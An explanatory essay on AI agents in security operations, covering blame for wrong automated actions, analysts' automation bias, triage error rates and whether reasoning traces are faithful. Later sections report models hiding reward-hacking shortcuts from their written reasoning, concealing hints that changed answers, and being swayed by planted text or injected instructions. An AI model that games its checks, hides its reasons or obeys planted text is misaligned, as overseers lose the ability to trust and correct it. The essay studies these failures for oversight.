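Matthias feared that nobody would be to blame, while Elish feared that the wrong person would be blamed. Both can happen in the same incident, because people who want an answer but can't find a culprit may blame whoever was closest to the incident.

Some philosophers reply that no gap exists. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap would result from how people choose to assign responsibility, and that the technology doesn't make one inevitable. People decide whether to use a machine they can't fully predict. Although the payroll company could not foresee this error, it could foresee that some verdicts would be wrong. A haulage firm is likewise responsible when one of its lorries crashes, even though it couldn't know which one would.

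I think this reply shows that the company is accountable, but not that anyone deserves blame. The company let the agent isolate servers, so it must explain the late wages and put them right. But if it had tested the agent, given it the maintenance calendar and kept someone on call, the isolation might have been an accident. Some of Matthias's gap would then remain, but only for blame, and people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault.

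Elish's warning still applies despite the reply, because a company that chose to deploy the agent can point to the name in the approval log. In the 02:12 version, the analyst had no maintenance calendar and perhaps a minute or two to decide. An inquiry that stopped at the analyst would leave the agent's permissions as they were, and the next contractor could set off the same failure.

### Do analysts notice wrong advice?

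Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. Approving the mistaken isolation would be an error of commission, and an analyst's failure to look for an intruder because the agent never mentioned one would be an error of omission.

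The most direct evidence on security analysts comes from a Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested the company's agent with 167 outside analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that users had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and could open a file with its reasons. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know that an AI was involved.

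The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors and presented them as the agent's. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious, each with plausible reasons for the label.

| Email and the agent's verdict | Wrong answers, analysts without AI | Wrong answers, analysts shown the verdict |
|---|---|---|
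| Malicious, labelled harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, labelled malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 35% | 14% |

Analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack (p = 0.001). The difference for false "malicious" verdicts could easily be due to chance. If judging a containment request is similar to judging an email, an approver might therefore have approved the mistaken isolation about half the time, with or without automation bias.

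The verdicts helped when they were right. Bono had also told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so agreeing was sensible. But an analyst who agrees because the AI is usually right adds little protection when it is wrong.

Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent judges harmless, because they mostly agree with it. Microsoft's product already works this way, so the company has an interest in that conclusion. The trial also supports having people judge a sample of closed alerts without seeing the AI's verdict, since analysts who never saw it caught 83% of the planted attacks. The review would have to be limited to a sample because analysts working this way would also raise many more false alarms.

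Each analyst faced only one planted attack, so the comparison between 17% and 46% is based on 108 judgements. The analysts were working on another company's email and were paid $35 to $85, depending partly on their speed. They might take more care when their own employer is at risk.

Earlier research gives some reason to expect that. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no automation bias in four. Many of the nine studies used online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did something close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. But Bono's participants were professionals doing a realistic task, and the effect was large.

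Training or selection may reduce how often people follow incorrect AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at West Point, the US military academy, had about 60% lower odds of following such advice than the general public, after adjusting for age, sex, experience with AI and performance in practice rounds.

The effort of disagreeing matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. An approval screen with a single button for "yes" and a form for "no" creates the same problem.

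*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands (31% of queries) or improve their writing (22%), and kept the high-stakes decisions for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, reported that the analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. But GPT-4 had no access to the security operations center's systems and could not have investigated an alert on its own.

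Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that looked up the evidence for an alert in a university SOC and drafted the report. Analysts reused its output in over 90% of the cases where they consulted it. The researchers spent 14 months in the SOC, and other analysts used the assistant for the last four. Use was voluntary, and the study did not measure how often analysts caught the assistant's mistakes, so the high reuse rate could reflect good work by the assistant, uncritical acceptance by analysts, or both.

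Thurner and colleagues' interviewees rated over-reliance the greatest of the risks they were shown, above hallucination, and a few admitted they did not always verify a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue and inexperience, and said analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI. One SOC manager expected the habit to grow: "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" If he is right, a rule making analysts answer for every approval could weaken the sense of responsibility it depends on.

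### Do explanations help?

Security experts often ask for AI tools that explain their output. For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept AI output, even when it was less accurate, if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is a concern for anyone who relies on approval as a safeguard, because a good explanation could lead people to approve a less accurate verdict. However, the study measured attitudes and did not test whether participants spotted wrong advice. *Navigating Autonomy* (2024) has the same limit, as Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 people about what security experts need from AI tools.

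Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured performance. Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation:

- When the screen showed only the AI's confidence, they judged 65% of alerts correctly.
- With two or three sentences of reasons, they judged 71% correctly.
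- With a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the recommendation (for example, a different source address), they judged 78% correctly.
- With a confidence bar and reasons they could open underneath it, they judged 82% correctly.

Participants read the prose explanations quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took more time and effort. Nobody worked without an explanation. Rajhans does not report separately on alerts where the AI was wrong, so the better scores could come from rejecting bad advice more often or from accepting good advice more often.

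Results from real use are less encouraging. In a small pilot study, *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu and colleagues found that analysts made little use of an explainable AI tool in their SOC and that it did not make them more accurate.

None of these studies shows that explanations help security analysts detect wrong advice. Bono's trial couldn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the analysts who saw the agent's reasons also saw its verdict. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research outside security, which suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the contractor's booking would probably help the payroll analyst more than a paragraph about stolen credentials. The same research found that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before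 seeing its recommendation, which fits the performance of Bono's control group.

Analysts may also want explanations to protect themselves. A University at Buffalo study based on 32 interviews found that practitioners consider whether an AI's conclusion is convincing enough to act on and defensible enough to justify later. An analyst who fears being blamed for the AI's mistake has a reason to approve a well-argued verdict even if they doubt it, because the recorded argument will help justify the approval if the verdict turns out to be wrong.

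### 300 approvals in a shift

Suppose an analyst receives 300 approval requests in an eight-hour shift. The analyst has 96 seconds for each request if they take no breaks and do nothing else, or 84 seconds if meals and handover take an hour.

That is enough time to read an alert. Bono's analysts spent about 50 seconds on each email, and Rajhans's participants around 20 seconds on each simulated alert. It isn't enough to find out whether a contractor had permission to work on the payroll server. If *k* of the 300 requests each need a ten-minute check, such as a phone call, the time left for each of the others is

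(28,800 − 600*k*) / (300 − *k*) seconds.

Ten such checks leave 79 seconds for each remaining request, and thirty leave 40 seconds. Forty-eight checks take the whole shift, leaving the analyst no time to look at the other 252 requests. An analyst who tries to meet the conditions for a fair approval on some requests therefore cannot meet them on the rest.

Requests also arrive unevenly. If an attack or a badly judged maintenance job produces 20 in ten minutes, the analyst has 30 seconds for each. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people, which would give analysts more requests to check.

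High accuracy creates a further problem, because approving is right almost every time and the analyst may learn of a wrong approval only days later, or never. At 99% precision, the figure Microsoft states for its automatic containment, three of the 300 requests in a shift are bad. If the analyst catches half of the bad requests, one or two still get through each shift with the analyst's name on them.

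More time alone might not fix this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as mixed. The effect of time pressure may depend on the task. Even with ten minutes, an analyst who had no access to the maintenance calendar would probably still approve the isolation.

### Should a person still approve every action?

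Experts at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 argued for moving beyond "human-in-the-loop", the practice of having a person approve an action before it takes effect. Companies will soon run thousands of AI agents, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026). People cannot meaningfully approve everything those agents do.

Approval also takes time during an attack. If each request takes 96 seconds, one behind five others waits eight minutes before anyone opens it, almost four times as long as the whole automatic isolation took at QNET. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is riskier than acting on a misclassified alert, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. That is a good argument for locking accounts that can wait until morning, but a poor one for isolating a payroll server a few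 hours before payday.

Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, argues that agents need human authorisation that others can verify. An approver may know something the agent doesn't, such as the contractor's schedule. An attacker can also sometimes manipulate an agent by planting instructions in an email or document it reads, and an approval step gives a person a chance to stop the resulting action. Both advantages depend on the approver looking beyond the agent's own summary. Verification can prove that a particular analyst clicked "approve", but not that the analyst understood the request.

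Trent (2026) takes a position between the two in *Don't Anoint the Agents*. He writes that delegating a task to an agent does not delegate the accountability, and that a board or regulator will want a name, a team and a log. He would limit what an agent may do without asking, and warns against letting it bypass the human on high-impact actions. Routine actions could then run without individual approval, but someone would still own the agent and be able to stop it.

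I find advance approval more convincing than approval of every action, mainly because people can make the decision when they are able to look into it. A head of security who considers on a weekday afternoon whether an agent may isolate the payroll server can ask when the payroll runs, find out how contractors book their work, and say no. An analyst asked to approve the same action at 02:12 can do very little of that. The weekday decision is therefore a much better basis for holding someone responsible, provided the head of security did ask.

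It would also make the remaining approvals more meaningful. If policy gates (fixed rules outside the model) allowed routine actions and sent only 10 of the 300 to the analyst, the analyst would have up to 48 minutes to review each one, enough time to call the contractor.

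## How often are AI security verdicts wrong?

The value of an approver or a policy gate depends on how many wrong verdicts reach it, and published error rates vary widely. In tests from 2026, AI systems missed between 0% and 70% of attacks, and the better systems raised few false alarms. Much of the variation comes from differences between the tests. For example, a model that does well when given the right log file may do badly when it has to find the file itself.

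### ALERT-BENCH: the AI has to find the evidence

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which the AI starts with one alert and has to search for everything else. The test replays four days of recorded telemetry, including a multi-stage attack, through a log-search system of the kind SOCs use. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity. The AI can look up related alerts, search for a user or network address, and count how often something happened. It must then close the alert or pass it to an analyst.

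The researchers used GPT-4.1 throughout and varied how it organised the investigation. The model dates from April 2025 and is old by the standards of late 2026.

| Method | How the model investigates | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and answers in one pass | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each one after seeing the last result | About half |
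| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Reviews its own verdict and may change it | About half |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then may change its verdict | 70.2% |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest and cheapest method, did best. It raised only one false alarm, so it judged almost 93% of all alerts correctly, but it missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts. Closing every alert without reading it would have been correct 82% of the time.

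Searches that found nothing often preceded a missed attack. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, or that the AI searched for the wrong user, machine or hour. In the payroll case, an agent that looked for earlier activity under a misspelled account name would find none and might close the alert because of it. None of the five methods checked whether the AI had searched enough. Four of them also found fewer records before closing an alert than before passing one on, although nobody else reviews the decision to close.

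Of the 602 attack alerts missed across the five methods, 211 followed an investigation that found no records. In the other 391, the AI found records and still closed the alert, so empty searches don't explain most of the errors. Some attacks may also be so hard to investigate that the AI would have misjudged them even after a better search.

Self-review made the verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but turned 79 correct ones into errors, mostly false alarms. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 before review to 67 after. Self-Refine usually changed verdicts without retrieving any new record, so it was reinterpreting what it had already read. A note in the case file that the AI checked its own work is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

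The five methods often missed different attacks. A company that ran all five and passed on every alert that any of them flagged would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), along with 143 false alarms. The same GPT-4.1 missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts in AIDA, the researchers' own design, which has separate AI agents challenge and judge each verdict. The model inside a security product is therefore a poor guide to how often the product is wrong.

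The sample has a serious weakness, because two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line instruction to pass on everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. That instruction would be much less useful on a busy public website, where broken links and faulty software can cause the same errors all day. The sample also contains only two alerts about an intruder gaining higher privileges, which is closer to the payroll case than web scanning is.

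Most of the missed alerts came from an attacker probing a website. A single scan sets off many alerts, and a SOC could still catch the attacker if the AI forwarded one of them. Missing 40% of alerts therefore does not mean missing 40% of attacks.

### Canale: counting whole attacks

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The simulation produced about 415,000 events a day, including 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. Canale counted an attack as lost only if the AI had closed every alert about it.

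In a two-day run with 73 attacks, conventional software combined warning signs into alerts and detected 39 attacks. A Gemini model then read each alert, along with up to 25 of the underlying events and some information about the people and machines involved. It could close an alert if it judged the alert harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

| Setup | False positives per day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
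|---|---|---|
| No AI triage | 32.7 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) |

Without search tools, both models removed about 90% of the false positives from the analysts' queue, which is why a SOC buys such a product. They also removed between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks. With search tools, Gemini 4 removed fewer attacks but left almost three times as many false positives in the queue.

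Every event the models cited was in the material Canale had supplied, so the errors came from misjudging real events. A reviewer who only confirmed that each cited log entry existed would have missed these errors. Gemini 4 also sometimes gave different verdicts when given the same alert twice, even on the setting meant to make its answers repeatable.

Gemini 4's loss rate is based on only 39 attacks, so its true rate in this simulated world could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 46%. Canale ran the model with low reasoning effort, so a higher setting might do better. The simulated company also had complete logs and faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would. Canale lost far fewer attacks when fixed rules limited which alerts the model could close.

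The AI's verdict is also only one of the stages at which an attack can be missed. The detection software missed 34 of the 73 attacks before Gemini read anything. With Gemini 4 as the final stage, 27 of the 73 reached an analyst.

Unfamiliar attacks caused more errors. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts, leaving out ten types of attack. The model wrongly closed 11% of alerts for the attack types included in training and 36% of alerts for the types left out. Canale then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which gives a model points for good answers. In six runs, the share of unfamiliar attack alerts it wrongly closed rose to between 43% and 86%.

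The scoring may explain the increase. The model gained 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. It gained half a point for sending an attack to an analyst and nothing for sending a harmless alert. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* points on average, and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5*p*. Closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4, so a model that learned this rule perfectly would close an alert even if it estimated a 39% chance of an attack. Canale could not test whether the model had learned the rule. Few heads of security would knowingly choose that threshold, and a customer would not find it in the product's settings.

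Attackers can also sway verdicts by planting text, such as a plausible excuse for their activity, in the data that the AI reads.

Canale also measured how often containment was wrong. When the AI's verdicts triggered containment automatically, 2 of the 16 actions a day, or one in eight, hit harmless activity. The precision Microsoft states for its own automatic containment implies at most one in a hundred. The automatic system contained 17 attacks, typically within 8.9 minutes, while people who reviewed every alert contained 32 but typically took 28.7 minutes.

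### Newer models and real alerts

Newer models appear to do much better when they don't have to search for the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) supplied the recorded network traffic needed to judge each alert. Of 100 alerts, half of them attacks, GPT-5 judged 98 correctly and missed two attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96 correctly and missed none. In a second set with only five attacks, each model missed one.

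The same models did worse on complete investigations. The researchers gave them 25 incidents with several questions each, such as how the attacker got in and what they took. Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82% of the questions correctly but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. Even when most answers are right, one wrong answer can lead responders to isolate the wrong machine. Early mistakes also often spoiled later answers. For example, a model that couldn't extract a malicious file from the network traffic couldn't analyse it either.

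Real alerts are even harder to classify. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, by Khanna, Nandan and colleagues at CrowdStrike (2026), used alerts from Windows computers that analysts in a large SOC had labelled. In a sample of 1,000, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised only 47% of the malicious alerts, although it was right 96% of the time when it called one malicious. It had no special training for the task and worked from the alert record alone, so an agent that could investigate might do better. In ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1 with Direct-Prompt also raised almost no false alarms but closed alerts for many real attacks.

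Khanna and colleagues also trained their own system on about 390,000 labelled alerts, and it reached 82.6% accuracy. A second model estimated how likely each verdict was to be right. The researchers set a confidence threshold at which 98% of the "benign" verdicts were correct, because analysts had said they would be comfortable closing alerts automatically at that level. On alerts from the following week, only 90.8% of the "benign" verdicts above the threshold were correct, so about 9% of the alerts the system would have closed were malicious, up from 2%.

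A successful trial before purchase doesn't guarantee the same error rate a few weeks later, because attackers change their methods and the company installs new software and hires new contractors. A deployer that relies on a threshold has to keep measuring the error rate.

Tests of later models are appearing. *SecRespond* (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.7 and covers incidents in which the attacker has already broken in.

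### Errors in the written summary

A correct verdict can still lead to a wrong account of the incident. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied the final summary that auditors, lawyers and affected teams read. They recruited 18 security analysts at Google and chose 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. For each incident, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a summary from the full case notes, excluding the human-written summary.

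Fifteen of the analysts read the case notes and compared the two summaries without being told which was which. They made 211 comparisons and preferred the human summary in 61% of them. They said the AI summary omitted important details in 35% of the comparisons and contained inaccuracies in 42%. Malware incidents were the hardest, with omissions in 62% of comparisons.

Some of the errors would matter in a dispute. One AI summary implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, but its first stage had already run. According to another, a support engineer had told a user to change their password, but the notes showed only that the security analyst had recommended this to the support engineer. A similar mistake in the payroll case could misidentify who approved the isolation.

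The figures come from the reasons analysts gave for their preferences, and several analysts judged each summary, so they are not a count of errors in 211 separate documents. The prompt also asked for two or three sentences without technical words, which makes omissions likely. Analysts mentioned factual errors in the human summaries in only 4% of comparisons, though one complained of "hallucinations" in a summary a person had written. In 41% of comparisons, analysts praised the AI summary for being more complete.

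The results improved when people edited the AI's drafts. Analysts corrected at least some facts in 59% of 75 drafts. Two analysts who had not taken part earlier then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons, preferred the human summary in 11%, and found the two about equal in the rest.

That is good evidence that AI drafts can be useful, but it doesn't show how many errors survived the editing. The original writers may also have been working under pressure during an incident, while the editors had a finished case. Part of the improvement could come from a second person's review. Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes with the same notes.

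### What vendors' accuracy figures measure

CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its Charlotte AI triage product had "a more than 98% agreement rate" with the decisions of its experts. CrowdStrike also states in a datasheet that the product prioritises alerts "with +98% accuracy". Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because the AI and the experts could both wrongly close a real attack. The company had trained the AI on millions of its experts' decisions, so the AI may have learned some of their mistakes.

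CrowdStrike's researchers reported 82.6% for a different system tested on different alerts, so their result doesn't prove the 98% false. Their labels also came from analysts. A researcher running a simulation knows which events are attacks, having planted them, but the label in a real SOC is usually somebody's judgement. In Bono's trial, analysts working without AI missed 17% of the planted malicious emails.

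Microsoft advertises that its phishing agent "improved verdict accuracy by 77%" and "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". Both figures come from Bono's trial. The 77% is the relative improvement of analysts who used the agent over analysts who did not, so it doesn't measure the agent's own accuracy. A rise from 40% to 71% correct would count as 77%, and so would a rise from 50% to 88.5%.

Microsoft's announcement left out an important qualification about the other figure. Bono reported up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute of an analyst's time, because the agent put suspicious emails at the front of the queue and analysts reached them sooner. A customer reading the announcement could easily think that the agent finds 6.5 times as many attacks in total.

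According to Petri's *Microsoft Security Copilot Expands with Phishing Triage Agent for Faster Incident Response*, the same agent resolves 90% of false positives automatically. Canale's models removed about the same share, but also removed roughly a third or more of the attacks. Microsoft's agent may do much better on emails, but the 90% figure doesn't show whether it does, because it counts only harmless messages, and an agent that closed everything would resolve 100% of those.

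An accuracy figure can also look good because most of the alerts are harmless. If 2 of every 100 alerts are attacks, an AI that closes every alert is 98% accurate but misses every attack. In the sample that Khanna and colleagues used for Claude Opus 4.6, about six in ten alerts were malicious, so closing every alert would have scored about 40%. Some tests are too small. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a triage agent with perfect scores on six invented alerts.

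A buyer can learn more by asking how many attacks the test contained, how many of them the AI closed, and who decided that they were attacks, but the answers would still describe only the vendor's alerts. To learn whether the agent confuses its contractors with intruders, the buyer has to test it on its own maintenance jobs. Tsegai and colleagues note that some activity stays ambiguous until an AI can consult records such as approved maintenance, so the result may depend as much on the company's records as on the product.

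### Why wrong closures go unnoticed

When an AI isolates a healthy payroll server, the payroll run fails, so someone soon finds the mistake and the company can correct the agent's permissions.

When the agent wrongly closes an alert, nothing changes on the server, and the case file contains a verdict of "benign" and a reasonable explanation, just as it does for thousands of alerts that the agent closed correctly. The company may discover the error if the intruder encrypts the data, if a later alert leads an analyst back to the server, or if an outsider reports stolen data for sale. The company may never discover it if the intruder copies the bank details and leaves.

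This also distorts what the agent learns. Microsoft says its triage agent can use analysts' feedback only when they explicitly provide and approve it, and so far only for email and collaboration alerts. Analysts mostly see the alerts the agent passed on, so they can report that one of those was harmless, but seldom that the agent closed an alert about a real attack. Such feedback could gradually lead the agent to close more alerts.

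Rechecking closed alerts at random is a slow way to find missed attacks. Suppose that one alert in 1,000 comes from a real attack and the AI misses 40% of those, as Direct-Prompt did in ALERT-BENCH. About one closed alert in 2,500 is then a missed attack. A reviewer who rechecked 100 closed alerts a week and never made a mistake would find one roughly every six months. Until someone discovers the attack, the company will count the alert as a false positive that the AI resolved.

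## Does the AI's written reasoning show why it reached its verdict?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text researchers call a chain of thought. Security products offer some version of this text as the reason for a verdict, so it is often the first thing an investigator reads after a mistake. But it often leaves out something that changed the model's answer, and it can be just as convincing when the verdict is wrong.

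### Plausible, faithful and checkable reasoning

People who sell or ask for "explainable" AI can mean any of three properties:

- Reasoning is plausible if it makes sense to someone who knows the subject.
- It is faithful if it reports what actually moved the model to its verdict.
- It is checkable if other people can compare its statements with the logs or other records.

Suppose the payroll agent left this reasoning trace: "An account ran a remote command on the payroll server at 02:10. This account does not normally do so. No maintenance was scheduled. The credentials are probably stolen." Most analysts would find that plausible.

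Now suppose that the account was called "temp-admin", and that the agent would have closed the alert if the same contractor had used an account called "j.martin". The name changed the verdict, but the trace omits it, so the trace is unfaithful. The trace also gives an analyst little to check, because the agent cited no earlier logins to show what was normal for the account. The agent had no access to the maintenance calendar, so "no maintenance was scheduled" was a guess.

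A faithful trace could have been much less convincing. If the agent had written that it isolated the server because of the account's name, any analyst could have confirmed the name and seen that it was a poor reason to take payroll offline.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers can't yet reliably read a model's reasons from the billions of numbers inside it, so they change what the model sees and watch what happens. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out a common version of the test:

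1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer, for example C.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

If the model switches its answer to B, as the professor's hint suggested, and writes a page of chemistry reasoning without mentioning the professor, the written reasoning counts as unfaithful. The faithfulness score is the share of switches in which the model acknowledged the hint.

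Anthropic researchers ran the best-known study of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a long, detailed explanation is not evidence of faithfulness. When the researchers trained models in a setting where using the hints raised their score, the models learned to use them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

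Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and included DeepSeek-R1 to compare the results with Anthropic's. The models answered 498 questions with the same six types of hint, and the hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Faithfulness therefore seems to depend heavily on which model a product uses, and a vendor that replaces the model may change how far customers can trust the traces.

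The models acknowledged a hint least often when it was their own earlier answer (35.5% of the time) or a user's opinion (53.9%). Both kinds of hint are common in a SOC, where an agent reading a case file may find a previous verdict on the same account or a note from an analyst who suspects an intruder. If either one changes the agent's verdict, the trace may still read as if the agent had reached it independently from the logs.

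These percentages depend on a judgement about whether a passing reference to a hint counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three methods of making that judgement gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Researchers also dispute what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* defends the view that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might prompt a model to look again at answer B, find a good argument for it, and choose B because of that argument. The trace would then omit the hint but still give real reasons for the answer. The test can also err the other way, because a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. Other researchers therefore cut the reasoning short or insert errors into it, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the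 written steps probably didn't determine it. Young notes that results from this method vary a great deal from task to task.

None of these tests used security alerts, but a deployer could run a similar one by giving the agent the payroll alert again with the account renamed "j.martin" and everything else unchanged. If the verdict changed from "stolen credentials" to "benign" and neither trace mentioned the name, the deployer would have evidence that the name affected the verdict, which it could not have found by reading the original trace. It would need to run each version many times, because models can give different verdicts on identical alerts, as Gemini 4 did in Canale's simulation.

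### Why better-looking traces can be worse records

A developer may try to train away reasoning they dislike, for example by using reinforcement learning to subtract points whenever a model's reasoning trace mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Both earn the same score, so training can strengthen either behavior.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the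 model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.

If that 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, but the number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, so anyone who judged the model by reading its traces would have reported an improvement.

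The run was small and did not feed into any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant in that second run. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two runs can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

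A well-meaning security vendor could make the same mistake. It might ask analysts to rate the agent's explanations, then train the agent on the ratings. Analysts will probably prefer clear, confident explanations. They might give a poor rating to "I could not find a maintenance record and assumed there was none," even though it would be the most useful sentence in the payroll file. Training could then teach the agent to stop writing such sentences.

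Leaving the written reasoning out of the scoring helps, but may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this reasoning can become less informative. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that rewards a certain kind of answer can also change the reasoning it writes. Another is that future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

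Training can also repair some of the damage. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models with degraded reasoning and trained them to write traces that were more informative about their outputs. This restored most or all of what the models had lost. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives the mathematics behind the approach. Let *X* be the input, *Z* the trace and *O* the output. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) measures how much the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output when the reader already knows the input. If *Y* is the one property of the output that a reviewer cares about, such as whether the model took a shortcut, then

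*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*).

The first term on the right is what the trace reveals about that property, and the second is what it reveals about the rest of the output. Training raises the total, but in principle the whole increase could come from the second term. The paper acknowledges this, and argues that no property should become harder to detect as long as training only adds information to the trace.

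A trace can score perfectly on this measure and still be false. "No maintenance was scheduled, so the credentials are stolen" is an excellent guide to what the payroll agent did next, but the formula does not test whether maintenance was on the calendar.

### Products often show a summary

The reasoning text in a case file may be only a summary of what the model wrote. The software developer Willison reported in 2025 that, for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, a second, smaller model summarised longer reasoning. This affected only around 5% of cases, and customers saw the rest in full. Newer commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually give customers only a summary. If an outsider runs a hint test on such a model and the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the model left it out or it was lost in summarising.

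A security product may then add its own explanation, as Microsoft's triage agent does, and that explanation may omit things that were in the trace. Young's keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. A keyword search is crude, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves little room to mention a hint. Still, a gap that wide matters to a SOC that keeps only the final explanation. If an analyst's note swayed the agent, the only record of that might have been in the trace, which is missing from the case file.

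Some automatic actions, such as those of Microsoft's attack disruption, may have no written reasoning behind them. If a decision tree triggers an isolation, any written explanation comes from a person or another program. That explanation can be accurate, because engineers can follow the tree step by step, but only if somebody kept the tree and its inputs.

### AIDR: reasoning in three to five steps

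Long traces are also slow to produce and tedious to read. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called AIDR that gives its reasons in three to five short points, and presents those points as an audit trail.

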